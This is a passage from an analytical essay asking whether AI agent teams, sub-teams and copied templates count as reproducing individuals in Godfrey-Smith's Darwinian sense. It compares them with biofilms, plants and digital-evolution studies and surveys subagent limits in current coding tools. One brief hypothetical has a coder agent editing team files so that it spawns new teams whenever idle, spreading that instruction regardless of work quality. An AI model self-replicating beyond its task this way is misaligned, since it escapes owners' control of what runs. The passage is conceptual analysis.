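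Suppose one agent starts each new team and calls in the rest from the four files. The founder may bring a copy of the memory store or leave it behind. The owner may allow any of the five agents to found a team, or only the lead. These two choices give four versions.

| Version | Bottleneck | Reproductive specialisation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory not copied, any member can found | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
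| Memory not copied, only the lead can found | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Memory copied, any member can found | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Memory copied, only the lead can found | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Without the memory store, the new team begins as one agent with four short files. It has to rebuild its notes and working habits almost from scratch, so the bottleneck scores 1. A stricter judge might give it 1/2, because the files already describe each role separately, whereas a fertilised egg contains no separate plan for the liver.

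If the founder brings the store of notes, the new team starts with all the notes from earlier months. It still lacks the old team's conversation histories and unfinished jobs, so there is some narrowing, and a score of 1/2 seems right. A new aspen trunk similarly starts only partly afresh.

Reproductive specialisation is 0 when any member can found a team. Ereshefsky and Pedroso report that Godfrey-Smith likewise gives sponges a 0, because any fragment can grow into a new sponge. If only the lead can found teams, the other four agents are like worker bees, and the score is 1. This is the most debatable of the scores. The lead spends most of its time on bug reports, while a queen bee specialises in reproduction. The owner could also let the tester found teams by changing a setting, whereas a muscle cell can't be turned into an egg that way. Either difference might justify a score of 1/2.

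Integration is 1/2 throughout. The agents have different jobs, apart from the two coders, and the team has its own sandbox, although the service maintains that boundary for it. The agents depend less strongly on one another. If the owner removed the tester, the coders could go on writing repairs, and the main effect might be that more bad repairs got through, whereas a body that loses its heart dies. Copying the memory store affects how soon a new team reaches this level of integration, but it doesn't change the score, because an established team is equally integrated either way.

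The version in which only the lead founds new teams, without taking the notes, comes closest to a clear case of team reproduction, and its scores are close to those of *Volvox*. A team founded with a copy of the notes would probably resemble its parent more, even though its bottleneck score is lower. The scores do not measure how much the offspring inherit, so a high score is not evidence that a team's useful habits will survive copying.

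### What the marks do in an agent team

One of the marks, the bottleneck, matters here partly for the same reason it does in animals, where a mutation in an egg can change the whole body. A line added to the lead's file just before a new team starts can change the whole team's work. Suppose the line tells the lead to give each coder only one program file at a time. The coders' repairs become smaller, the tester has to run more often, and the reviewer sees each change with less context and may send more changes back.

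A team can spread a change to all its members without producing a new generation. If the tester writes in the shared memory store that the payment tests are unreliable, every other agent can read the note and act on it the same day. An animal has no comparable way to change the genes in all its cells at once, which is a large part of why starting from a single cell matters so much to its evolution.

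The bottleneck also makes the parts of an animal alike, but it does this much less for a team. Cells in the same body have nearly the same genes and become different by using them differently. The tester and the reviewer differ from the start because they run from different files. Restarting them from those files removes any differences they picked up from their histories, but their instructions still differ.

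The larger difference is that agents in an ordinary team don't multiply at one another's expense, so a rule that only the lead may found teams has no competition to suppress. The team scores high for specialisation because it has this rule, but the score doesn't show that the rule solves a problem.

Letting any member found teams would not by itself create such a rivalry, because if every founder passes on the same four files, later teams will be the same whichever agent founded them. But suppose founders could edit the files first, and one of the coders added an instruction for coders to found a new team whenever they had nothing to do. Coders with that instruction would found more teams, which would inherit it, so the instruction could spread even if the coders' repairs were poor. If only the lead could found teams and edit their files, coders could no longer spread an instruction in this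 way. Specialisation would then help prevent rivalry, as it does in animals, although the lead could still add a similar instruction to its own file.

Integration keeps more of its usual importance, because it bears on whether the team is the right thing to count. Suppose the owner swapped reviewers between the repair team and a rival and gave both teams the same bugs as before. If the teams worked just as well after the swap, each role file would be useful more or less by itself, and it might make more sense to trace the descent of single files. If both teams did worse, something in their success would belong to the combination. That would be a reason to treat the team as more than the sum of its files when we ask what has been copied. (It would be wise to try several rivals, since one bad match could have other causes.)

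### The objection from biofilms

Some philosophers think the marks are too strict even for biology. Ereshefsky and Pedroso discuss biofilms, such as dental plaque, which are communities of microorganisms that live on a surface in slime they produce. In plaque, one species of bacterium attaches to a tooth, others attach to it, and the mature film releases cells that can start a new film elsewhere.

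The members of a biofilm often depend closely on one another. In one kind, bacteria near the surface use up the oxygen, others in the oxygen-free depths make hydrogen sulphide, and a third group in between recycles it. The biofilm's slime holds enzymes that help with digestion and protects the cells from antibiotics. Ereshefsky and Pedroso therefore score integration as intermediate or higher. They score reproductive specialisation as intermediate, because in some biofilms only free-floating cells start new biofilms. But they score the bottleneck as zero, because a biofilm forms when cells gather from different places.

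They argue that this zero is misleading. They say Godfrey-Smith links bottlenecks to the power of natural selection to produce new traits, rather than only to make existing traits more or less common. A mutation at a narrow stage can affect the whole organism and so change the background against which later mutations appear. But bacteria can pass genes to their neighbours without reproducing. Some researchers think this exchange constantly produces new strains in long-lasting infections, which helps the community survive the immune system. If so, a new gene can spread through a collective that has no bottleneck.

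This point applies well to agent teams, because a shared memory store spreads discoveries much as gene exchange does. A team that copies its notes gets a lower bottleneck score, but this doesn't imply that it will be worse at developing new ways of working.

The usual reply is that the marks come in degrees, so a low score doesn't exclude anything. In his review of Godfrey-Smith's book, Sterelny says this means we don't have to decide whether a wolf pack passes some threshold for reproducing. A population of packs might be a marginal case at one time and a clear one later, and we can study what changed it. This answers anyone who thinks the marks impose a strict test, but it is less effective against Ereshefsky and Pedroso, who know the marks are graded and object that the grading puts biofilms too low.

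Their argument has another limit that matters more for the repair team. They accept that biofilms don't have parent–offspring relations, and they conclude that a thing can be a biological individual without reproducing. They therefore prefer to define individuals as interactors in Hull's sense. On this view, a running team might be an individual, but that wouldn't give it any descendants to count.

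Godfrey-Smith's comparison of two animals, which Ereshefsky and Pedroso describe, helps in deciding whether a team reproduces or only its members do. An aphid passes its symbiotic bacteria to its young through its ovary, so the insect and its bacteria can form a single line of descent. The Hawaiian bobtail squid depends on bacteria for camouflage, but it takes them in and flushes them out, and the squid and its bacteria have separate lines of descent. Godfrey-Smith counts the squid and its bacteria together as an organism, but not as something that reproduces as a unit. Ereshefsky and Pedroso reply that bacteria in a biofilm are bound together much more tightly than the squid and its bacteria, since they share DNA as well as slime.

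A fork resembles the aphid, because the four files go to the new team together. If an engineer takes a lead from one company's team, a reviewer from another's and two coders from a third, the new team is more like the squid or the biofilm, because no earlier team passed on that combination, even if its members work extremely well together.

In *Reproduction Expanded* (2022), the philosopher Maureen O'Malley raises a broader concern about using animals as the standard. She points to single-celled organisms that spread their reproductive strategies over several generations, and to partnerships whose lineages reproduce in different ways. For an agent team, this suggests that scoring one copying event in isolation could be a mistake. An owner might fork only the files most months but copy the notes as well once a year. The bottleneck would score 1 in most months and 1/2 once a year, and neither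 score would describe the yearly pattern. The marks could still be useful, but we would have to apply them to the whole cycle.

### Digital cells and flocks

Researchers have also built software collectives whose parts do multiply and compete, so we can see what happens when the marks serve their usual function.

Moreno and Ofria (2021), in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, put digital cells on a 60-by-60 grid. Each cell follows a small program, which can mutate when the cell reproduces. A cell collects a resource and, when it has enough, can use some of it to place a daughter on a neighbouring square, replacing any cell already there. The parent's program determines whether the daughter stays in the parent's group or founds a new one.

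In earlier experiments by Heather Goldsby and colleagues, each group of cells had a separate space. When a group had earned enough resources, the software cleared another space at random and put one of the group's cells there. Moreno and Ofria removed the separate spaces and let the cells' own programs found new groups. They tried four sets of conditions, combining one or two levels of grouping with resources that were either spread evenly or arranged so that medium-sized groups collected more.

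Under all four, cells in the interior of a group came to reproduce less than cells at its edge. This helps the group, because an interior cell that reproduces destroys a neighbour in the same group. Cells also gave more of the resource to members of their group than to unrelated neighbours. Some new groups budded off and went on cooperating with the parent group, while others appeared at the parent group's edge or in its middle and then replaced it.

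In two strains, an unusual number of cells killed themselves, accounting for 2 per cent of deaths in one strain and 15 per cent in the other. Moreno and Ofria disabled the instruction that cells used to kill themselves and made the altered cells compete with the originals. The originals won 18 of 20 contests in the first strain and all 20 in the second. They also won at least 18 of 20 against altered cells that died at random at a similar rate, so the benefit came partly from which cells died and when. The suicides are hard to explain as good for the cells that died. But Moreno and Ofria say that selection for helping relatives could also produce them, so they don't by themselves prove that the groups had become individuals.

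Moreno and Ofria built in some of what we would otherwise want to see evolve. The software gives each group a tag that its members use to recognise one another, and a new tag always starts with a single cell, so the groups have a bottleneck by design. Cells in an old group lose the ability to add to it, and soon afterwards they can no longer collect the resource through the group. Moreno and Ofria concede that this is heavy-handed, because it in effect enforces a cycle of birth and death. The restraint, the sharing and the timing of self-destruction did evolve, but these belong to the other two marks.

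Le, Watson and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Collective Reproduction via Evolving Neuronal Flocks*, simulated flocking creatures called boids and predators that hunt them. A small neural network steers each boid, using information about nearby boids, the nearest predator and its own energy. When a boid has enough energy, the simulation creates an offspring with a slightly altered network. The boids eventually formed a stable ring, which grew and then divided in two. Between steps 2,000 and 3,200, a single flock dominated and its average size rose. The number of flocks then increased to two and the average size fell sharply. One of the offspring rings later divided as well.

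Le and colleagues compare this to cell division and call it collective reproduction, but it looks at least as much like the buffalo herd, because the boids multiply and the flock grows and splits without passing through a bottleneck. The first offspring flock also didn't clearly inherit its parent's organisation. The ratio of "soldier" boids to "workers" fell as the parent flock grew but stayed steady in the offspring, which Le and colleagues attribute to a lower threat from predators. They leave measuring group selection and studying reproductive specialisation to future work.

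The simulation also had more group behavior built in than the word "emergent" might suggest. Le and colleagues supplied the two roles and the basic tendencies to keep apart, line up and stay together, although the networks control how strong these tendencies are. They stress that they didn't directly reward boids for forming groups, but they programmed predators to turn back when they meet three or more soldiers, which can make it safer to stay near others. The later journal version by Le, Levin and colleagues (2025), with the same title, again describes the flocks as cohesive units that reproduce collectively.

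The boids don't seem to be simple reproducers, any more than the repair team's coders are, because the simulation copies them automatically when their energy passes a threshold. Moreno and Ofria's digital cells are a harder case because, although the simulation copies them too, their inherited programs contain the instructions to reproduce. A mutation can change how often a cell reproduces and where it puts its daughters. The simulation could then count as part of the cells' world, like the chemistry that real cells rely on.

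Nothing in the coders' file does a similar job. If the file contained inherited instructions for starting more coders, and different versions of those instructions led to different numbers of copies, the coders would be more like the digital cells, even though Anthropic's service still ran them. They could then compete with one another inside the team, and it would matter a great deal whether the team had a bottleneck and which members were allowed to found the next team.

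## Spawning a sub-team: growth or reproduction?

When the repair team's lead sets up two coders and a tester for a large repair, we could say that there are now two teams, or that the original team has grown from five agents to eight for the afternoon. Botanists have argued about a similar choice for much longer, because many plants grow what look like new plants out of themselves.

### Ramets, genets and the scattered dandelion

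In 1977 the plant ecologist John Harper introduced two words that help distinguish growth from reproduction. A *ramet* is one of the separate-looking plants, such as a single aspen trunk with its leaves. A *genet* is the genetic individual, meaning everything grown from one fertilised egg. An aspen grove may contain thousands of ramets but only one genet.

Several biologists have argued that only genets are evolutionary individuals, so a plant that makes another ramet has only grown. As Godfrey-Smith explains their reasoning, an oak has many branches, and we count it as one tree. An aspen grove also branches, but underground, and it would be odd if hiding the connections changed the number of individuals. Violets spread by runners, which are flimsier than aspen roots, but new violets form in much the same way as new aspens. André Ariew and Richard Lewontin therefore concluded that if a tree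 is one individual, so are a violet and all its ramets together.

A dandelion can make seeds without sex, and the seedlings are then clones of the parent. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued, also in 1977, that all these clones are parts of one long-lived individual, even though each grew from its own seed. At any time, some parts are drifting as seeds while others are growing, flowering or dying. Natural selection could have kept the parts joined, but scattering suits the resources that dandelions live on. Janzen described the whole as "a very large tree with no investment in trunk, major branches, or perennial roots". He said much the same about aphids, which alternate between sexual and asexual generations.

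Janzen meant that the plants are literally parts of one thing. This is a stronger claim than saying they are copies of one type, since copies could still be parent and offspring.

### Bacteria and old branches

Godfrey-Smith replies to Janzen that bacteria evolve even though they can divide without producing anything genetically new. He adds that Janzen's principle would make human identical twins two parts of one scattered individual.

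His other reply is that clones are never genetically uniform. *Individuals* includes a striking calculation by the biologists Austin Burt and Robert Trivers. Cells in a human body divide about 10¹² times a day, and each division has roughly a 10⁻⁹ chance of changing any given letter of the DNA:

10¹² × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000

So each letter changes in about 1,000 cells a day. Since a letter can change into any of three others, every possible single-letter mutation happens somewhere in the body hundreds of times a day.

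The differences matter more in plants. Two branches of an old oak may have been growing separately for hundreds of years, and each makes its own pollen and seeds, so mutations in one branch can reach the next generation. Parts of an aspen clone may have been diverging for thousands of years. If genetic sameness made these parts one individual, we would need to know how much sameness was enough.

We also can't work out where a plant begins and ends from the descent of its parts. The growing tips of the grape Pinot meunier have three layers of cells, and a mutation in the outer layer distinguishes it from Pinot noir. Cuttings preserve all three layers, so an outer-layer cell in France is more closely related to an outer-layer cell in New Zealand than to the inner-layer cell beside it. Similarly, when an agent team is forked, the fork's reviewer file descends from the original reviewer file,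 not from the coders' file stored next to it, but we wouldn't usually conclude that the two reviewers are one team.

The point about mutations is weaker for software, since two files can match exactly. But the argument from bacteria doesn't depend on mutations, and it shows that identical files can belong to different teams, though not that every additional team is an offspring.

### Multiplication and replacement

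For Godfrey-Smith, the kind of reproduction that matters to evolution must allow multiplication, not just replacement, so a caterpillar that becomes a butterfly hasn't reproduced. The parent doesn't have to survive. When a bacterium divides, neither half has to be the original, but there are now two bacteria instead of one.

In many species, most of the animal's cells die during metamorphosis, and the adult develops from what is left. This resembles the fresh start an egg provides, so a life-cycle stage with few cells can't by itself distinguish reproduction from metamorphosis.

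Reproduction depends on whether the process could produce more than one offspring, not on how many it produced on a particular occasion. A couple with one child have reproduced, and so has a team that its owner forked only once.

### Sub-teams in current products

Several programming tools can start subagents, agents that another agent sets up for part of a job. In March, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the pattern as widely supported. A subagent that starts helpers of its own leads a small sub-team. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the example of a reviewer that starts a separate verifier for each problem it finds.

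The table compares the two arrangements in Anthropic's Claude Code with the one that OpenAI's *Subagents* describes for its coding agent, Codex. Users can change the default limits on subagents, but the single layer of teammates is fixed.

| | Claude Code subagents | Claude Code agent teams | Codex subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts one | The main agent or a subagent, with or without a request | Only the lead, with or without a request | Codex, when the user explicitly asks |
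| Depth of nesting | Three layers below the main conversation | One layer of teammates | One layer |
| Number at once | 20 running in a session | No fixed limit | Six open threads |
| What the new agent receives | A task message and usually the project's instructions | A task message, the project's instructions, tools and skills | Safety settings and any settings its own file leaves out, such as the model |
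| What happens at the end | It returns a result, and the main agent can usually resume it | The list of members disappears but the task list stays | Codex collects the results and closes the threads |

OpenAI recommends keeping the one-layer limit unless deeper delegation is necessary. With more layers, a broad instruction can set off repeated rounds of delegation, which use more computing power and are harder to predict.

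OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, limits each agent to five active children by default. If a user allowed three layers, there could be as many as 155 descendants at once:

5 + 25 + 125 = 155

In Claude Code, by contrast, all the subagents in a session share 20 places. A reviewer that starts 15 verifiers could leave too few places for another subagent that needs helpers, so subagents can compete for them.

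Most new subagents start a fresh conversation with a task message from their parent, so they receive very little of the parent's experience. Some differences can still pass down. If the main agent runs on the large model Opus and starts a reviewer on the smaller Haiku, the reviewer's helpers also run on Haiku by default. But the helpers' instructions normally come from role files that the whole project shares.

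Claude Code has an exception called a "fork", a subagent that receives the entire conversation so far, along with the same instructions, tools and model. A fork inherits far more than an ordinary subagent does, but it copies a conversation rather than a team's configuration. It also can't start another fork, so this inheritance stops after one step.

According to Anthropic, the main agent can resume most finished subagents with their full histories, even after the user restarts Claude Code and returns to the same session. Claude Code deletes those histories after 30 days by default. A role can also have a memory folder that lasts from one session to the next. The folder is tied to the role's name, so two copies of a reviewer normally write to the same notes.

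### A sub-team that finishes and shuts down

Suppose the repair team's two coders and tester finish the large repair, return it to the lead and shut down. This is best described as temporary growth of the original team. The three agents worked in its workspace, on one of its jobs, and used its notes, where anything useful they learned remains.

A mule can't breed but is still the offspring of a horse and a donkey. Likewise, an individual sub-team doesn't lose its status as offspring merely because it has none itself. But horses and donkeys belong to populations in which breeding is normal, whereas sub-teams of this sort all end the same way. If none of them ever founds another, there are no grandchildren, and whatever made one sub-team better than the next can't spread by descent.

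The lead might resume the three agents a week later, if the software allowed it. That would be more like a dormant bud opening than a birth, because the same agents would return with the same histories.

Someone who applied Godfrey-Smith's starting definition literally could dispute the verdict, because the sub-team is a new group, an existing team caused it, and both are teams. Someone interested in multilevel selection of the first kind might also count the three new agents towards the repair team's fitness. Janzen's argument does not support calling this growth, because the lead wrote new instructions, so the sub-team is not a clone. A follower of Dawkins and Hull would agree that the original team has no descendant, since nobody copied its files.

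### A sub-team that stays and founds others

Now suppose payment bugs keep arriving, so the owner keeps the sub-team running. She saves its instructions as files, gives it a memory store and lets one of its coders act as lead and start sessions. After a few months, the payments team has added a rule to its files requiring the tester to replay every failed payment before approving a repair. When refund bugs also pile up, the team uses those files to set up a refunds team.

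The refunds team has the rule, but the original repair team doesn't. If teams with this rule do better work and so get more chances to found teams, the rule can spread. This is reproduction, or at least close enough for evolution to occur.

The verdict would change if the payments team had to use the original team's four files whenever it founded another team. The refunds team would then start without the rule. However long the chain of teams grew, each new team would start from the original files, so the teams in between would help spread those files without passing on any changes of their own.

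The payments team's own descent from the repair team is less clear, because the lead wrote its instructions from scratch. To find out whether the lead passed anything on, the owner could compare the instructions that several leads wrote for sub-teams with similar jobs. If leads from stricter teams tended to write stricter instructions, the sub-teams would be inheriting strictness even though no file was copied. If the instructions depended on the job and not on who wrote them, calling the repair team the parent would explain little about the payments team.

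None of the arrangements in the table gives a sub-team all these abilities. Claude Code, for example, can keep role files and notes after a session, but its subagents work within a single session and its teammates can't set up teams of their own. The payments team would need extra software or broader permissions.

Griesemer would dispute the verdict because the refunds team contains no part of the payments team. Dawkins's followers would say that only the files have descendants. Bourrat might accept that the teams have offspring but stress how easily the owner could stop them from reproducing by withdrawing a permission. In OpenClaw, when a user changes the limit on nesting, agents that are already running gain or lose the tools for starting others, so a payments team could lose the ability to reproduce without any change to its files or memory.

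### Identical copies for a busy week

After a bad software release, the company has 300 bug reports instead of the usual 50. The owner starts five more copies of the repair team from the same stored files and with the same memory store. When the backlog is gone, she shuts the extra copies down.

Codex has an experimental feature that does something similar with single agents. The user supplies a spreadsheet in which each row lists, for example, a part of a program that needs checking, and Codex starts one worker per row. Each worker must report exactly once. Codex waits for the whole batch and puts the results in a new spreadsheet.

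Janzen would be right to call the five extra teams growth, but wrong to do so because they are identical to the first. By that reasoning, a bacterium dividing into identical daughters would also be growth. A bacterium's daughters come from that bacterium, so they inherit any mutation it has. The five teams all come from the stored files, so if the fourth develops an unusual way of dividing up the work, a sixth won't inherit it from the fourth. Anything the fourth writes in the shared notes is available to all the teams.

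Counting these copies as offspring would also give odd results. The repair team would have five offspring because the company released bad software, while a rival team whose company tested its releases properly might have none and so look less fit. The number of copies measures how much work there was, much as the number of leaves on a tree measures its size.

Someone who counts each running team separately could dispute this, because there are six of them, and being identical doesn't make them one. But even if we count six teams, they are more like siblings started from the same files than parents and offspring.

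The platform that replaced its worst teams every Sunday also started exact copies of teams, but it gave each copy its own memory, ranked it separately, and later copied its files if it did well. An owner's edit to one copy could therefore reach that copy's descendants. Starting an identical team can be growth in one company and reproduction in another. It may not be clear at the start which it will be, because an owner who wanted help with a backlog might later decide to keep one of the extra teams and develop it separately.

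### A team moved to a newer model

When a better model comes out, the owner changes the model in the repair team's files, starts the new version and switches off the old one. The new version may write longer repairs and disagree with the reviewer more often. Whether we call it the same team with a new model or a new team with old instructions, the number of working teams is the same as before.

This is replacement. It may matter a great deal to the people who use the repairs, but it doesn't increase the number of teams, and no amount of repetition would. Suppose a company has 60 teams, moves each one to a new model every year, and loses a tenth of them each time because they work badly afterwards. After ten moves, about 21 are left:

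60 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 21

The survivors may be better than average, so selection has occurred. But it worked only by eliminating teams, and it would eventually run out of them.

If the owner tried the new model in a second copy and kept both versions working, she would have forked the team, and the second version could be its offspring. Stored configuration history makes the distinction between replacing a team and forking it less clear, because an owner can switch an old version off in March and bring it back in June beside the new one. The change in March is only a replacement when it happens, but by June there are two teams that can develop separately.

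Someone who thinks the model is the most important part of a team might insist that the new version is a new individual of the same kind, caused mainly by the old version. The starting definition would then count it as an offspring. A follower of Dawkins and Hull would more likely say that the owner edited one line of an existing replicator. Under Godfrey-Smith's condition, we don't have to decide whether the team kept its identity, because either way the owner has no more teams than before.

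### Three questions about a sub-team

If a new team adds to the number of teams rather than replacing one, the cases suggest three questions to ask about it. Does it outlast its task? Can it found further teams? Do those teams inherit its differences? These questions are adapted from the conditions that Godfrey-Smith applies to strawberry runners.

| New team | Outlasts its task? | Can found further teams? | Passes on its differences? |
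|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-team that finishes and shuts down | No | No | No |
| Payments team | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it uses its own files or notes |
| Extra copies for the backlog | No | No | No |

The moved team isn't in the table because it fails the proviso. Even if its owner later lets it found teams that inherit the new model, the earlier move wouldn't count as reproduction.

Outlasting the task is the least strict of the three requirements. Many plants die soon after they set seed. A sub-team could likewise start two others during a long job, pass its methods to them and then shut down, and it would be unreasonable to say it had left no offspring. It is still useful to ask whether a sub-team outlasts its task because, in current products, helpers usually end with the job or session that produced them, as do any helpers they started.

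The question about differences is the hardest to answer from a product's settings. A settings file lists permission to start teams, but a team can start hundreds of others without influencing what they are like. An owner would have to compare the new teams with their founders, preferably over several rounds. If the new teams resembled their founders no more than they resembled any other team in the company, she could learn little about selection from a long record of which team started which.

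### Why separation is not on the list

A sub-team that stays in the lead's workspace may still count as offspring, even though it hasn't separated from its parent. Godfrey-Smith lists physical separation among the most obvious everyday signs of reproduction, but doubts that it matters much to evolution. Ramets can stay connected while exchanging little and hardly depending on one another.

A strawberry runner can also break by accident. If reproduction required separation, a gardener could turn growth into reproduction by stepping on a runner, although both plants would go on growing and making runners as before. Similarly, the payments team would become an offspring when a network failure cut its connection to the original team, and would stop being one when an engineer restored the connection.

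Separation also doesn't show that a team is independent in the way that matters. In Claude Code, a subagent can work in its own temporary copy of the project's files, so that its edits don't interfere with anyone else's. It still reports to the agent that started it, and it may end when its task does. Conversely, two teams that have run for years, each with its own files and descendants, could exchange messages every day and still be independent.

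A connection between two teams can matter because of what passes through it. If they share a memory store, a discovery by either may spread to both and to every team they start, which would make it hard for their descendants to stay different. But the owner would notice this when she asked whether each team's differences pass to the teams it starts. She would learn nothing more by checking whether the two teams ran on the same machine.

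## Who the parent is when a template is reused or another developer copies a team

Thirty users have started teams from the repair team's template, and an outside developer has copied the same files. These teams keep working after their first job. Anyone with access can fork them, and a fork will include any changes their owners have made. It is harder to tell which earlier team, if any, is the parent of these teams.

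Godfrey-Smith's definition requires definite parents. We can watch a parent bacterium divide. But a user who starts a team from the template may never have heard of the repair team, which its owner may have shut down months earlier.

### The team, the template or neither

We could call the thirty teams offspring of the repair team, because the template's text came from that team's files, or offspring of the template, because the service read it when the users started the teams. We could also call them siblings with a common source and no parent team.

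The choice of parent depends partly on whether the individual is the configuration or the running team. If configurations reproduce, the template can be a parent, because it is itself a configuration, and the repair team's configuration is a grandparent. If running teams reproduce, a template that has never run can't be a parent, but it could be a stage between one team and the next. Godfrey-Smith allows for odder cycles, such as the "hypercycle", a model from research on the origin of life in which W produces X, X produces Y, and so on until something produces W again. He says we can think of the whole series as one reproducing thing whose parts are spread out in time.

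The sibling answer fits if an engineer instead writes the template from scratch and publishes it before any team has run from it. Thirty teams started from this template have a common source, but no earlier team helped produce them. Their files could match the other thirty teams' files word for word, so we can't tell from the files alone whether a team has a parent.

### A causal test of parentage

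We can ask whether changing a trait in the supposed parent would have changed that trait in the new team. This test fits what Godfrey-Smith wrote to Dennett about Hal, that structure in the parents has to lead to similar structure in the next generation.

Suppose the owner publishes the template in March, when the reviewer's file contains a rule to reject any repair without a new test. If the file had lacked that rule, the template and the thirty teams would have lacked it too, so the repair team passes for this trait.

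In June, the owner adds a rule that the tester must run the login test twice. In September, a user starts a team from the template, which still contains the March text. The new team would be the same whether or not the owner had added the June rule, so the repair team fails the test for that rule and for anything else it learned after March. It also fails for anything its agents learned before March that the owner didn't write into the files. A fork of the repair team's own files in September would have included the June rule.

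Despite these failures, the September team descends from the repair team as it was in March. Similarly, a child conceived from frozen sperm is still the donor's child, however much the donor has changed since the sperm was frozen.

The date does matter for explaining why some teams have more descendants than others. Users might choose the template in September because they have seen how well the repair team works now. If it works well because of the June rule, the team is getting more descendants because of a rule that they don't inherit.

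Used alone, the test counts too many things as parents. It would include the owner, since a stricter owner might have written stricter instructions, and the model, since a different model would have changed all thirty teams. The definition excludes both because it requires parent and offspring to be of the same kind, and neither is a team.

The test can also miss a real parent. A user might copy the rule about new tests from the repair team when he would have added it anyway, because every team in his company has it. Removing the rule from the repair team would then have made no difference to his team. It is safer to test several traits, including some that nobody would add independently, such as a spelling mistake in the tester's instructions.

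Most public copies of agent instructions seem not to be updated when the original changes. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) used file histories from GitHub, a code-sharing site, to trace the spread of skills. Skills are packaged instructions that agents load for particular jobs. The data cover 2,193,119 cases in which a project's repository acquired a skill. Only 20.9 per cent of copies followed a later edit of their source. Seddik cites research in which 47 to 84 per cent of copies of ordinary code files adopted later security fixes.

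Seddik recommends that platforms distribute versioned references instead of copies, partly because fixes at the source rarely reach the copies. If the thirty teams used a reference that always pointed to the repair team's latest files, the June rule would reach them, and the repair team would pass the test for later traits too. But the teams would look less like offspring, because one edit would change all of them, and a user who wanted to keep his own change would first have to make a separate copy.

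### Cuttings and the outside developer

The repair team is the parent of the outside developer's copy, even though the team's owner never agreed to the copying. Similarly, an apple tree grown from a stolen cutting is still a descendant of the tree it was cut from.

If a nursery sells a cutting from its own Red Delicious tree, that tree is the parent and the original tree in Iowa is a more distant ancestor. Similarly, if the developer took the files from a public catalogue whose editor had copied them from the repair team's owner, the catalogue's copy is the parent and the repair team is a more distant ancestor. The text has a definite source, but an observer may be unable to identify it.

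Seddik's results show how hard it can be to identify where a copy came from. When someone added ten or more skills to a repository at once, the method treated an earlier repository as the source if it already held at least half of the skills the method recognised. For 1,534 folders, installation software had recorded where the skill came from. The method dated 94.6 per cent of these copies to within a week of the record, but it identified the recorded source in only 26.7 per cent of cases. It usually selected a catalogue that held more of the same skills. Seddik therefore treats the results as evidence about distribution rather than authorship.

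The developer also changed the model and the tools, so his team's instructions come from the repair team, its model from another company, and its tools, say, from one of his earlier projects. The team's parts have separate lines of descent, like the cell layers of a Pinot meunier vine. The vine's pollen and ovules don't come from its outer layer, so a seedling wouldn't inherit a mutation in that layer, but a cutting would, because it keeps the layers together.

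A colleague can also copy the developer's team in two ways. If she copies his whole folder, including the name of the model and the tool settings, the combination passes on intact, as in a plant cutting. If she takes only the instructions and runs them on a third company's model, only the instructions have another descendant. We can therefore trace the instructions to the repair team and the tools to the earlier project, while the combination started with the developer. How closely his team resembles the repair team depends on how much the instructions shape its work on a different model.

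The comparison with the grape is imperfect because all of Pinot meunier's cells have a common ancestor, probably in medieval France. The developer's team comes from several sources, which makes it more like a marmoset. Marmoset twins usually exchange cells in the womb, so each is born with a mixture of cells from two fertilised eggs. A marmoset still has parents, and the team can too, provided we know which parts came from which source.

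A copy's source can also change after the copy is made. Seddik found that modified copies of skills gained the ability to run commands mainly because people adopted another version of the skill, not because they edited the copies themselves. Likewise, an owner who replaces her reviewer's file with one from another team changes that file's ancestry but not the rest of the team's.

### Parts, mergers and descriptions

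Another developer, Ana, copies only the reviewer's file and writes the rest of her team herself. Ben combines the repair team's lead and tester with the coders and reviewer from a rival team. Chloe reads an article in which the owner explains the roles and the order of work, then writes her own files without seeing the originals.

The table shows which earlier changes to the repair team would also have changed theirs, assuming the lead's file contains the rules for passing work.

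| Change to the repair team | Ana's team | Ben's team | Chloe's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stricter reviewer | Yes | No | Only if the article mentioned it |
| A more cautious tester | No | Yes | Only if the article mentioned it |
| A different order of work | No | Yes | Yes |
| A spelling mistake in the tester's file | No | Yes | No |

Ana's reviewer file descends from the repair team's, but it would be misleading to say that her whole team descends from the repair team. The repair team is responsible for only one feature of her team, much as a prion is responsible only for the shape of the protein it converts. Godfrey-Smith's definition requires a parent to be the main cause of the new individual, but doesn't specify how much of the individual the parent must account for. The number of files copied is a poor guide, because someone who copied only the lead's file and rewrote the other three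 would keep more of the team's organisation than someone who copied the other three and wrote a new lead.

Ben's team can have two parents, and he can take as much or as little as he likes from each, whereas a child gets about half its genes from each parent. Language models can also have one parent or several. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) distinguishes fine-tuned models, which developers make by training a single parent further, from merged models, which they make by averaging the parameters of several parents. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every model except the original has exactly one parent. This assumption works for a chain of fine-tuned models, but it would force us to leave out one of the parents of Ben's team.

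*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a system that would make such mergers routine. Owners could clone an agent, fork another lineage, start from a clean template, or recombine approved parts from two or more parents. The paper calls recombination "mating", although an outside "foundry" would do the work. The new agent would get its own identity and memory. If the foundry recorded which agent each part came from, mixed parentage would be easy to trace.

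The causal test allows any number of sources. If Ben took one sentence from each of twenty teams, each team would pass the test for the sentence he took from it, though none would be a definite parent.

Chloe's team is harder to classify because she copied no text. Godfrey-Smith accepted that Hal could descend from Herb and Alice by way of a computer, and an article is another indirect route. If the article is detailed enough that a different repair team would have led Chloe to build a different team, the repair team is a plausible parent. If it only recommends having a separate reviewer, Chloe could have got the idea almost anywhere. Followers of Dawkins would have to treat the plan of work as the replicator, because none of the original sentences survive.

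Comparing the finished teams wouldn't show whether Chloe had copied the plan or thought of it independently. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 137,470 skills and found that 66.8 per cent closely matched at least one other. In 95.3 per cent of matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. But Zhu and colleagues warn that some pairs may have developed independently, and a match doesn't show which skill came first.

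Comparing code can also miss a real parent. In one of their pairs, a developer had moved 26 blocks of code out of a security-testing skill and replaced its instructions with links to 24 other files. The two versions had no code in common, but the adapted one still carried the original author's name, and GitHub's fork record confirmed that it came from the original.

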